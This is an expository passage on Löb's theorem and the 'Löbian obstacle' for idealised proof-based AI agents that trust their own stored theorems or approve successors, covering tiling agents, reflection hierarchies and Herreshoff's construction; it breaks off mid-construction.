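# Self-trust and self-verification for AI agents that can read their own source code

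## Proof, provability and Löb's theorem

An AI agent that reasons by formal proof relies only on conclusions it can derive from a fixed list of axioms by fixed rules. If the agent can also read its own source code and memory, it can reason about its own reasoning and must decide how far to trust what it finds. For example, its memory may record a theorem as proved but no longer contain the proof. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to the obvious policy of believing whatever one's own prover has proved. Martin Löb found it while answering a question about arithmetic. Decades later, researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, took it up as a problem about self-trust.

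Löb's theorem has a short proof, but the proof depends on a few notions that are easy to confuse, especially a sentence being true, being provable, and being provably provable.

### Formal systems and Peano arithmetic

A formal system has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A proof of a sentence φ is one that ends with φ.

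A program can check a proof mechanically by testing each line of the list, and it answers yes or no after finitely many steps. Finding a proof is harder. A program can generate every possible list in turn and check each one. This search will find a proof of φ if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system for reasoning about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few of its axioms give the basic rules for addition, multiplication and "the next number". The rest are induction axioms: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether a given statement is one of them.

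From here on, T is any formal system at least as strong as PA. "T proves φ" means that a proof of φ in T exists, whether or not anyone has written it down.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

PA is about numbers, while proofs are strings of symbols. Kurt Gödel connected the two in 1931 by giving every string a number. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, each symbol first gets a small number, such as 1 for "0", 2 for the mark ′ that means "the next number after", and 5 for "=". To code a string, one raises the first prime to the number of the first symbol, the second prime to the number of the second symbol, and so on, then multiplies the results. The sentence 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Since every number factors into primes in exactly one way, one can also recover a string from its number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which decodes to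 0′, the system's name for the number one.

Facts about strings now correspond to facts about numbers. Sider's lecture notes, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, give a simple example: a string has exactly four symbols when its code is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and by no other prime. The false sentence 0 = 0′ ("zero equals one") has the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070, which passes this test. Being a correct proof is a far more complicated property, but a program can check it, and that guarantees that an arithmetical formula can express it. Logicians write this formula as Prf(x, y), meaning that x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y. For any two particular numbers, T proves the formula if it is true of them and proves its negation if it is false.

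The provability predicate Prov(y) is Prf with "there is a number x such that" in front. A program can always finish checking whether Prf holds for given numbers, but Prov describes the outcome of an unlimited search, and no program can decide it in general. "Prov of the code of φ" is usually written □φ and read as "φ is provable in T".

### Proved, provably provable, true

Three claims about 0 = 0 are easy to confuse because all of them hold. The first, that T proves 0 = 0, means that there is a proof in T, a finite string, whose last line is 0 = 0. The second, that T proves "0 = 0 is provable in T", means that there is a different proof in T, whose last line is the arithmetical sentence Prov(2430). The third, that 0 = 0 is true, is about the number zero and not about any string.

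A system is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. *The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016) notes that consistency is much weaker than soundness, since infinitely many theories in the language of arithmetic are consistent and many of those are false.

Almost everyone assumes that PA is consistent. On that assumption, adding the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" to PA gives a theory, PA*, that is also consistent. The mailing-list post *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements* (Raatikainen, 2006) explains that this is because PA cannot prove its own consistency, a result derived below. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA would refute the axiom, which amounts to proving PA consistent.

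So 0 = 1 is neither true nor provable in PA*. Yet PA* proves that 0 = 1 is provable in PA*, because the new axiom implies that 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, and any proof in PA is also a proof in PA*. PA* is therefore consistent but unsound, since its theorem that 0 = 1 is provable in PA* is false. For readers who doubt that PA is consistent, Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, points out that the same example works with a much weaker arithmetic in place of PA, and that a very weak system can then carry out the argument.

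PA* can contain this axiom without contradiction because the axiom doesn't specify which number codes the proof of 0 = 1. For each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, PA* proves that this number does not code such a proof in PA, but it also proves that some number does. A proof is finite, so it cannot combine all of these infinitely many results to contradict the axiom. Some structures satisfy every axiom of PA but contain extra "infinite" elements beyond the ordinary numbers, and in some of these structures an extra element satisfies the formula Prf for 0 = 1. Inside T, then, "some number codes a proof of φ" is a weaker claim than "there is a finite string that proves φ", even though we introduced the first as a translation of the second.

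Consistency fits into one sentence of arithmetic. Write ⊥ for some fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1; the consistency of T is then "not □⊥". Soundness does not fit into one sentence, because "everything T proves is true" needs a formula that picks out the true sentences. Alfred Tarski showed that arithmetic has no such formula: if it had one, one could build a sentence equivalent to its own untruth, which is the liar paradox. What remains is to state soundness piecemeal, by the soundness schema

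□φ → φ,

with one sentence for each φ. Putting ⊥ for φ gives "if a contradiction is provable, then a contradiction holds", which is just the statement that T is consistent. The schema as a whole asserts much more.

### Three conditions on provability

The proof of Löb's theorem uses only three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave an early version in 1939, and Löb tidied it up. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, in fact lists five conditions, but as Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, observe, the argument needs only these:

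- D1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a real proof of φ has a code number, and T can verify the arithmetic for that number. D2 holds because joining a proof of "if φ then ψ" to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and PA can prove that this always works.

D3 resembles D1 but is considerably harder to prove. D1 starts from an actual proof, which T checks. D3 is a theorem of T about an unspecified proof: if φ has a proof, then there is also a proof that φ has one. Proving D3 means carrying out the argument for D1 inside T, which the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes as about a dozen pages of tedious work. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), which had to supply every detail for a proof-checking program, also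 warns that D3 does not follow from D1. D1 does not mean that T proves φ → □φ for every φ, either. This implication means that if φ is true, it is provable, and there are many sentences for which T does not prove it.

Whether the conditions hold also depends on how one writes the formula for provability. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of the negation has a smaller code. If T is consistent, this variant picks out exactly the same sentences as Prov. T can still prove its own "consistency" when the statement uses Rosser's formula, because that formula does not meet all the conditions. Results of this kind therefore concern what T proves about a particular description of its proofs, and T can prove different things about two descriptions that agree on every actual case.

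### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Löb's proof is easier to follow after seeing a paradox in ordinary language, which he obtained from the method of the proof and included in his paper at the referee's suggestion. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence. Suppose B is true. Then, as B states, if B is true, A is true. Since we supposed that B is true, A is true. We have shown that if B is true, then A is true, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true. The paradox doesn't arise in arithmetic because arithmetic has no formula for truth. It does have a formula for provability, and Löb's proof has the same structure as the paradox, with "provable" in place of "true".

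Löb's proof needs a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, and Gödel's method provides one. Given the code a of a formula with a blank in it, let s(a) be the code of the formula produced by writing the number a into that blank. Consider the formula "Prov(s(a)) → φ", whose blank is a, and let f be its code. Writing f into the blank gives the sentence "Prov(s(f)) → φ", which we call L. By definition, s(f) is the code of L, so T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ. The same method works for any formula in place of this one, and logicians call the general result the diagonal lemma.

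Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Every line below is a theorem of T.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ). This is how we built L.
2. L → (□L → φ). One direction of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)). Line 2 has a proof, so by D1 its provability does too.
4. □L → □(□L → φ). D2 distributes the box over the arrow in line 3.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ). D2 again, on the right-hand side of line 4.
6. □L → □□L. This is D3.
7. □L → □φ. If □L holds, line 6 gives □□L, and line 5 then gives □φ.
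8. □φ → φ. The supposition.
9. □L → φ. Lines 7 and 8, chained together.
10. L. By line 1, L is equivalent to what line 9 has just established.
11. □L. Line 10 has a proof, so by D1 its provability does too.
12. φ. From lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ. The proof uses the supposition only once, at line 8, to turn "if L is provable then φ is provable" into "if L is provable then φ". The rest follows because line 9 is the content of L, so proving it makes L provable.

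The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial. If T proves φ, then T proves every conditional whose consequent is φ, including □φ → φ. So T proves the instances of its own soundness schema for exactly the sentences it already proves. Every instance may be true, as they all are for PA on the usual view, but T cannot prove the useful ones.

The paper was prompted by Leon Henkin's 1952 question of whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem implies that it is. For such a sentence H, T proves H ↔ □H and therefore □H → H, so by the theorem T proves H. Löb at first proved only this case, and the referee, who Halbach and Visser report was Henkin, proposed the general form.

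### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The hypothesis is then that T proves □⊥ → ⊥, which is the statement that T is consistent, and the conclusion is that T proves ⊥. So if T proves its own consistency, T is inconsistent. The theorem is usually stated in the equivalent form that no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency.

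The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. This proof needs no self-referring sentence of its own, because the proof of Gödel's theorem already uses one. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves "not □φ", i.e. that T has no proof of φ. If T has no proof of φ, adding "not φ" cannot produce a contradiction, and the enlarged system can prove this too. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to T produces a contradiction, T proves φ.

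The second theorem is not a reason to doubt arithmetic, though people sometimes read it as one. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem also does not rule out a proof of T's consistency in another system. Gerhard Gentzen gave one for PA in 1936, using a form of induction that PA lacks. The logic itself is very secure. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) used the proof-checking program Lean 4 to verify both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Robert Solovay's theorem of 1976. By Solovay's theorem, D1, D2 and a version of Löb's theorem stated inside T, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, yield every general law of provability that one can write with □ and the ordinary logical connectives.

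### Proofs in hand and proofs unseen

Löb's theorem takes nothing away from an actual proof. Given a proof of φ in T, one has φ in T, with no further principle required. T can even prove the matching statement about codes. For each particular number n, T proves

Prf(n, φ) → φ,

that is, "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". There are two cases. If n does code a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem and the conditional follows at once. If n does not, T proves that it does not, and a conditional with a refuted first half holds automatically. Either way someone has to look at n to find out which case applies, and looking at n means reading the proof.

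By ordinary logic, each instance □φ → φ of the soundness schema is equivalent to "for every number n, if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". T proves this for each particular n, but it proves the general statement only if it proves φ. An agent that reasons in T and has kept its proof of φ can therefore reread the proof and recover φ. If it has only a record that some proof existed, it has □φ, and to get from there to φ it needs the general statement, which covers proofs it has not seen.

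## The theorem in memory that the agent cannot justify

A hypothetical agent runs a chemical plant and may take an action only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. T here contains arithmetic and a description of the plant and the agent's hardware. On Friday the agent proves φ, the sentence "opening valve 3 is safe". It writes "φ: proved on Friday" on a list in its memory and deletes the proof to save space. On Saturday it needs to open the valve. A comment under the forum post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* gives the original version of this example, in which an AI believes something on Saturday because it knew it on Friday, although it kept no proof.

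Assume that the memory is perfect and the code has no bugs, since faulty memory is a separate problem that comes up later. The agent reads its own source code and reasons in T:

1. Only one instruction in the code adds sentences to the list, and the program reaches it only after the proof checker has accepted a proof of the sentence in T.
2. So every sentence on the list has a proof in T.
3. φ is on the list.
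4. So φ has a proof in T. That is, □φ.

The agent needs φ to open the valve, but it has only □φ. To derive φ from □φ, it needs □φ → φ, an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves such an instance only if T proves φ. D3 lets the agent derive □□φ from □φ, then □□□φ and so on, but none of these helps it derive φ.

In this case T does prove □φ → φ, because φ is a theorem, but the agent would still have to find that proof. Löb's argument turns any proof of the conditional into a proof of φ by adding some routine lines, so proving the conditional is not much easier than proving φ. The agent wanted a reason to believe any sentence on the list without knowing which sentence it was, and T doesn't provide one.

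The agent could search for the proof again and would eventually find it, but this might take far more work than it did on Friday. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes the same problem for a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant uses the same formal system and reports that it has proved the sentence the machine needs. The machine knows how a line-by-line check of the proof will turn out, but it still has to complete the check before it may act.

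The gap also appears when an agent thinks about its future. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares, models an agent that has a default action and an untrusted component that can suggest a different one. The suggestion must come with a proof in T that the suggested action's expected utility (its average value, weighted by probability) is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the proof is invalid. Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent never does worse than its default.

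The agent itself cannot reach that conclusion about its next step. By inspecting its code, it proves that its next action will be either the default or an action that is provably at least as good. To conclude that such an action is in fact at least as good, it needs the soundness schema. If T contained the instances needed here, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every possible action, including the disastrous ones, is at least as good as the default. An agent that never rewrites itself has the same problem, because in the model its future self is part of its environment, and leaving the code unchanged is also an action it must justify.

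### Why T should not allow the step

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* has a parable that makes T's strictness look more reasonable, even though the list is in fact reliable. A young mathematician accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor told her it was true, and she has carefully established that her advisor reasons by the same rules as she does. The advisor accepted it from her own advisor on the same grounds, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has followed the policy of believing whatever a reasoner like themselves has established, and nobody has ever proved the theorem.

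The comment about Friday and Saturday applies this to memory. The AI knew the sentence on Friday because it had known it on Thursday, and on Thursday because it had known it on Wednesday. A list with no beginning, in which earlier entries justify later ones, could contain a sentence that no one ever proved.

Any real agent was switched on at some point, so its records have a beginning. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* anticipates this objection and replies that ordinary mathematics can describe infinite histories. If a system contained the soundness schema for its own proofs, the story of the advisors could be turned into a formal proof of a contradiction in that system. This is a good explanation of why the policy can't be a theorem of T, but a much weaker reason to think that an agent whose records have a beginning, and whose list has only ever received checked proofs, would be making a mistake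 if it opened the valve.

### When the problem does not arise

Löb's theorem doesn't stop a programmer from writing an agent that simply uses its list. When the agent needs a sentence that is on the list, the program adds it to the current proof as an extra premise. If T is sound and the memory is reliable, the agent could have reached all the same conclusions by proving everything afresh. Another comment under the same post says that a designer who trusts other reasoners can likewise build an agent that accepts their output from the start. Such a built-in rule works whether or not T can justify it.

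The problem also does not arise for an agent that kept the proof, because it can check the proof again. But it cannot easily check its whole past. According to a further comment, a detailed memory of having worked through a proof could itself have been planted when the agent was made, and comparing every remembered step with the source code would take as much work as running the computation again.

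The agent runs into trouble when it has to justify this habit, for example when deciding whether to keep the code that consults the list or copy it into a new machine. Under its own rule, it must then prove that a program that acts on listed sentences will act safely, so it must prove that listed sentences are true.

The problem also arises when the agent treats its records like any other object. The comment about Friday and Saturday begins with a program that writes "a proof of X exists" to a laptop's hard drive, shuts down and reads the entry after a restart. It then extends the example to several laptops that run identical copies of the program and query one another. It is hard to say where the program's own reasoning ends in this example. If the agent has one standard for proofs it has just checked and another for everything it finds on a disk, its own records from Friday may fall under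 the second.

### Four requirements

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the problem its usual name in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They were mainly interested in agents that build successors, a term that also covers an agent's own later versions. They described four things that one would want from such an agent and that Löb's theorem makes difficult:

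- Indefinitely tiling trust: the agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on without end, while the strength of their reasoning never falls below some fixed level.
- Reflectively coherent quantified belief: if the agent believes that, for every number n, it can prove φ(n), then it believes that φ(n) holds for every n.
- Reflective trust: the agent can examine the program that produces its beliefs and actions and still endorse them.
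- Naturalistic trust: the agent treats a result from a system in its environment like the same result from the matching part of itself.

The word "tiling" comes from the image of successors repeating like identical tiles on a floor. Suppose a parent agent wants to build a child that also reasons in T and acts only on proofs that its actions achieve the parent's goal. By reading the child's code, the parent proves that the child will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. But the parent can't conclude from this that the child's actions will achieve the goal, for the same reason as the agent with the list.

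Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate reflective trust with an agent that starts out reasoning in PA+2. PA+1 is PA plus a soundness schema for PA, and PA+2 is PA+1 plus a soundness schema for PA+1. The agent can therefore prove that whatever PA+1 proves is true, but it cannot prove this about PA+2. When it reads its own code, it finds that its actions are controlled by a PA+2 prover, which it cannot justify. It can justify a PA+1 prover, so it rewrites itself to use one. Then it reads its code again and retreats to PA for the same reason, and there it cannot justify even a PA prover.

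The agent loses real mathematical theorems as it retreats to weaker theories. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a hydra, a branching tree that grows new branches after each cut. Every hydra eventually dies, whichever computable strategy the player follows. For any particular height, PA proves that hydras of that height die, but it does not prove that all hydras do. PA+1 does prove this, because it can show that PA has a proof for each height and that PA's proofs can be trusted. After its last retreat, from PA+1 to PA, the agent can no longer rely on the general theorem, although it has learned nothing that counts against it.

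Naturalistic trust shows how arbitrary the boundary of an agent can be. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes an AI that reasons in PA and finds an automated theorem prover. The AI carefully establishes that the prover also uses PA, then sees a useful lemma appear on the prover's display. It can conclude that the lemma has a proof, but it cannot use the lemma. If the same circuits were wired into the AI's own reasoning module, it could use the lemma immediately. The list in the chemical plant raises both this problem and the problem of reflective trust, because the agent's own reasoning produced the list and the agent also inspects it as a physical object.

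*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) restates the obstacle for logics of belief, where it affects any agent that can form beliefs about self-referring sentences. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) lists it among the known difficulties for agents that reason about more capable successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport consider Löb's theorem a serious obstacle to the proof-based approach and study agents that maximise expected utility instead.

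### Proofs too long to write, and conclusions with no proof

Weaver gives a version of the reflective problem in which, unlike in the chemical plant, nobody has ever written out the missing proof. A machine may have a short proof that some sentence is provable, and even a procedure certain to generate the proof, while the proof itself is astronomically long. The machine then knows it could prove the sentence with enough time and memory, which it will never have.

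One could handle the list, the assistant and the astronomically long proof by letting □φ permit the agent to take any action that φ permits. Weaver describes this change and then gives two cases it does not cover.

The first concerns quantified belief. An agent might prove φ(n) for each number n separately but never prove the general statement, and this alone is not strange. In Weaver's example, φ(n) is the claim that the first n digits of π do not contain a hundred 9s in a row. Perhaps every such claim is true and a computation confirms each one, but no single reason covers them all. It is stranger for the agent not to prove the general statement if it has also proved that every φ(n) is provable. One would then expect it to accept the general statement, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some system could always do so.

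Weaver shows that no consistent T can. Let A(g) be the sentence "g is not the code of a proof of ⊥ in T", where ⊥ is the contradiction 0 = 1. The following argument about an arbitrary number g can be carried out in T.

1. Either g codes a proof of ⊥ or it does not.
2. If it does not, a finite computation confirms this, and T can write out the computation as a proof. So A(g) is provable.
3. If it does, T is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including A(g).
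4. So A(g) is provable for every g.

T therefore proves that every instance is provable. If T could infer from this that A(g) holds for every g, it would prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, be inconsistent. Weaver notes that the four-step argument had already appeared in a 1962 paper by the logician Solomon Feferman.

Step 3 is the suspicious one, because it derives that A(g) is provable in the case where A(g) is false. T can't prove that this case never occurs, so showing that A(g) is provable in every case is weaker in T than showing that A(g) is true in every case.

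This result is more serious than the difficulty with a single stored theorem. When a sound T proves □φ, it also proves φ, so an agent with □φ can always recover φ by searching for long enough. With quantified belief, T proves that every A(g) is provable, but if T is consistent it has no proof of the general statement, so a longer search would not help.

In the second case, whose formulation Weaver credits to Cameron Freer, the machine proves "φ or □φ" without proving either half. The action is safe if φ is true, and φ is true if it is provable, so the action is safe either way. The machine ought to act, but it has proved neither of the sentences that permit the action, and adding □□φ, □□□φ and so on to those sentences may not help.

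For an artificial example of such a φ, take the sentence "if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent". If φ is false, then T proves that T is inconsistent. T then also proves φ, because a system that proves the second half of a conditional proves the whole conditional. Hence either φ is true or T proves it. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves "φ or □φ". But φ is an instance of the soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem T proves φ only if it proves its own inconsistency, which a sound T doesn't do. A sound T doesn't prove □φ either, since φ would then have to be provable, and the same reasoning rules out □□φ, □□□φ and so on. Weaver's remedy for both cases is a formal notion of what one has a right to assert, which belongs with the other proposals for changing the agent's rule.

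### Three principles that conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the obstacle to three principles, each of which seems reasonable.

The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that an agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. If the agent could predict every action of its successor, the successor would hardly be more capable than the agent. The agent must therefore reason about all the actions the successor might take, using general facts such as "the motors move only after the checker accepts a proof". The tiling principle is that an agent should be able to approve building agents much like itself. The naturalistic principle is that an agent should think of itself as part of the world, with no special boundary between its mind and everything else.

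Under the Vingean principle, the parent can't inspect the child's proofs beforehand, so it knows only that the child will have some proof for each action. The tiling principle requires those proofs to be in a system as strong as the parent's own. The naturalistic principle holds building the child to the same standard as opening a valve, so the parent must prove that the result will be good. Together, the three principles require the parent to infer that a statement is true because its own system proves it, without seeing the proof.

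Giving up any one of the three removes the conflict. A parent that could read all of the child's proofs in advance would not need the soundness schema, and a parent that reasons in T+1 can vouch for a child that reasons in T. In the list example, Saturday's agent corresponds to the parent and Friday's agent to the child. The unseen proof is in the past, but Saturday's agent needs the same inference as the parent.

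To give up the naturalistic principle, one can split the agent's decision rule in two:

- The agent may take an external action, such as opening a valve, if it proves that the action achieves the goal.
- The agent may make an internal change, such as rewriting its code, if it proves that after the change it will take only actions that it has proved to satisfy this same two-part rule.

The second half, which covers internal changes, no longer mentions the goal. To approve such a change, the agent only has to show that its later actions will be backed by proofs, which it can do by reading the code. The agent can therefore keep the part of its program that acts on the list of stored theorems. If every listed sentence states that some action satisfies the rule, and only checked sentences get onto the list, then every action taken from the list provably satisfies the rule, which is all the internal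 half requires.

The boundary between internal and external is essential here. Without it, the rule would be that an action passes if it is safe or if T proves that it passes. This definition directly implies, for any action, that if T proves the action passes, then it passes. Löb's theorem then gives a proof that the action passes, however dangerous it is. This rule is close to Henkin's sentence, which expresses its own provability.

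Someone still has to decide where the boundary lies, though. If the agent attaches a new processor, part of the world becomes part of its mind, and it is unclear which half of the rule should apply. An agent forbidden to make an internal change could build an external device that makes the change for it. The split also doesn't solve the problem of naturalistic trust. If the agent moves its list of theorems to a second machine, and that machine counts as external, then on Saturday the agent again has □φ and may not open the valve.

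## First position: let stronger systems vouch for weaker ones

T cannot prove its own soundness schema, but a stronger system can prove it for T. The most conservative answer to the Löbian obstacle leaves the agent's logic and its rule for acting unchanged, and ranks formal systems by strength. An agent relies on a proof it has not seen only if the proof is in a system ranked below its own.

System A vouches for system B if A proves every instance of B's soundness schema. From here on, the schema also covers formulas with a blank for a number. For each formula φ(x), it contains the sentence "for every number n, if B proves φ(n), then φ(n)". This schema is stronger than the version without blanks, and some results below need the extra strength.

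### A ladder of systems

T+1, T+2 and so on extend T as PA+1 and PA+2 extend PA, with each system adding the soundness schema for the one before it. Each system contains the ones below it, so T+2 vouches for T as well as T+1. By Löb's theorem, T+1 cannot vouch for itself unless it is inconsistent. The same is true of T+1 vouching for T+2, because T+2 proves everything T+1 proves, and vouching for T+2 would therefore mean vouching for itself.

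Anyone who believes that T is sound has good reason to accept the whole ladder. If everything T proves is true, then every instance of T's soundness schema is true. T+1 therefore has only true axioms, so its theorems are true too, and the same argument works for each later step. A programmer who would trust an agent that reasons in T takes on no new mathematical risk by giving it T+100.

But the agent drops a level each time it builds a successor, so it eventually reaches the bottom of the ladder. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, the bottom level is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent that starts seven levels up can approve a successor six levels up, which can approve one five levels up, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent is reasoning in ZFC itself and can't use the same argument again, even to approve leaving its code as it is.

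Starting from an infinite level does not help. The system T+ω combines the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. It vouches for every T+n, so a parent that reasons in T+ω can choose the length of the rest of the chain when it builds its child. But it has to give the child some T+n, because T+ω does not vouch for itself, and from then on the chain is finite.

One can continue with T+(ω+1), T+(ω+2) and so on. The labels are ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, followed by ω+1 and, much later, ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For example, one can step down from ω+1 to ω, but the next step must be to a finite number. If that number is 1000, at most 1000 steps remain. One could instead pick a finite number larger than any agent will ever need, but that is a separate proposal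 with its own difficulties.

### What each step down costs

A parent that moves down the ladder also leaves its child able to prove fewer theorems. The hydra theorem is one that is lost, and Goodstein sequences, named after the logician Reuben Goodstein, show the loss more exactly.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is then written in powers of 3, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on. For example, 4 is 2², which becomes 3³ − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, which becomes 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41. The sequence continues with 60, 83 and 109. It eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

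Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. The proof replaces the base with ω at each stage, so 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base from 3 to 4 does not change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 always lowers it. The ordinals therefore decrease even while the numbers grow. Because ordinals cannot decrease forever, the sequence must reach 0.

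These ordinals all lie below one called ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can prove there is no endless descent below any particular ordinal smaller than ε₀, but it can't prove this for all of them at once. So for each particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove the general theorem, that the sequence reaches 0 for every starting number. PA+1 does prove it, for the same reason it proves the hydra theorem.

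Higher steps lose theorems of the same kind. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, measure a system by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which is roughly the point up to which the system can rule out endless descents. They start from ACA₀, which also deals with sets of numbers but proves the same arithmetical theorems as PA, and has ordinal ε₀. Adding a soundness principle once raises the ordinal to ε₁, the next ordinal of the same kind, and adding it α times raises it to ε_α. An agent that steps down therefore loses a range of proofs that some process will end, and it may need such proofs to show that a program it wants to run will stop.

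### Memory and planning need opposite rankings

On Saturday, the agent in the chemical plant reads a theorem that it proved on Friday. It can accept the theorem without the proof only if Saturday's system vouches for Friday's, so the agent's level must rise over time. If memory were the only concern, the agent could reason in T+1 on the first day, T+2 on the second, and so on forever, and each day it could accept the records of every earlier day.

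Planning instead requires the agent's level to fall over time. On Friday, the agent decides whether to leave Saturday's agent in charge of the valve. Saturday's agent will act on proofs that Friday's agent has not seen, so Friday's system must vouch for Saturday's. An agent whose level falls in this way can approve its future self, but that future self cannot use the records.

No two consistent systems can vouch for each other, although doing so would meet both demands.

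1. Since B vouches for A, B proves that A is consistent.
2. A can check that proof, so A proves "B proves that A is consistent".
3. Since A vouches for B, A proves "if B proves that A is consistent, then A is consistent".
4. So A proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem A is inconsistent.

The same argument with A and B swapped shows that B is inconsistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) states the result for loops of any length. The result holds even if each system proves only that the next is consistent, which is much weaker than vouching for it.

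An agent can partly get around this by recording only theorems it proved in a weaker system than the one it currently uses. Suppose that on Friday it reasons in T+6 but records only theorems it proved in T+4. On Saturday it reasons in T+5. Friday's system vouches for Saturday's, and Saturday's system vouches for the records. But on Sunday the agent reasons in T+4 and can no longer accept them. Each stored theorem is usable for only a limited time, and to extend that time the agent must prove it in a weaker system, where fewer theorems can be proved.

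### A ladder with no bottom

For planning, the obvious remedy is an infinite descending sequence of systems D₀, D₁, D₂, …, where each Dₙ contains T and the soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁. The first agent reasons in D₀, its successor in D₁, and so on. Since every system contains T, no agent ever reasons in a system weaker than T.

The definition looks circular because it defines each system in terms of another that it hasn't yet defined. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a result by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition. Unfortunately, every theory in this sequence is inconsistent.

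The proof uses Löb's theorem. Let I be the sentence "every Dₙ is inconsistent". T can carry out this argument:

1. Suppose that T proves I.
2. Every Dₙ contains T, so every Dₙ proves I. In particular, Dₙ proves that Dₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Every Dₙ vouches for Dₙ₊₁, so Dₙ also proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent.
4. So every Dₙ is inconsistent, which is what I states.

T has now proved □I → I, so by Löb's theorem T proves I. Then D₀, which contains T, proves that D₁ is inconsistent. But D₀ also proves that D₁ is consistent, so D₀ is inconsistent, and so is every other system in the sequence.

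Step 3 of this argument requires that T can prove that every system in the sequence vouches for the next. Without this requirement, endless chains are possible. A program can list an infinite sequence of consistent theories extending PA in which each theory proves the next one consistent. But PA cannot prove the general statement that every theory in such a sequence does this, by a theorem that Łełyk and Walsh credit to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay.

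### Herreshoff's repair

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to arrange this, which he and Yudkowsky presented in their 2013 paper. It makes each soundness axiom depend on a condition that PA can confirm for any particular number but not for all numbers. The condition for n is that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice and far stronger than PA. Take T to be PA. Dₙ is then PA plus, for each formula φ(x), the axiom

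if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every x, if Dₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

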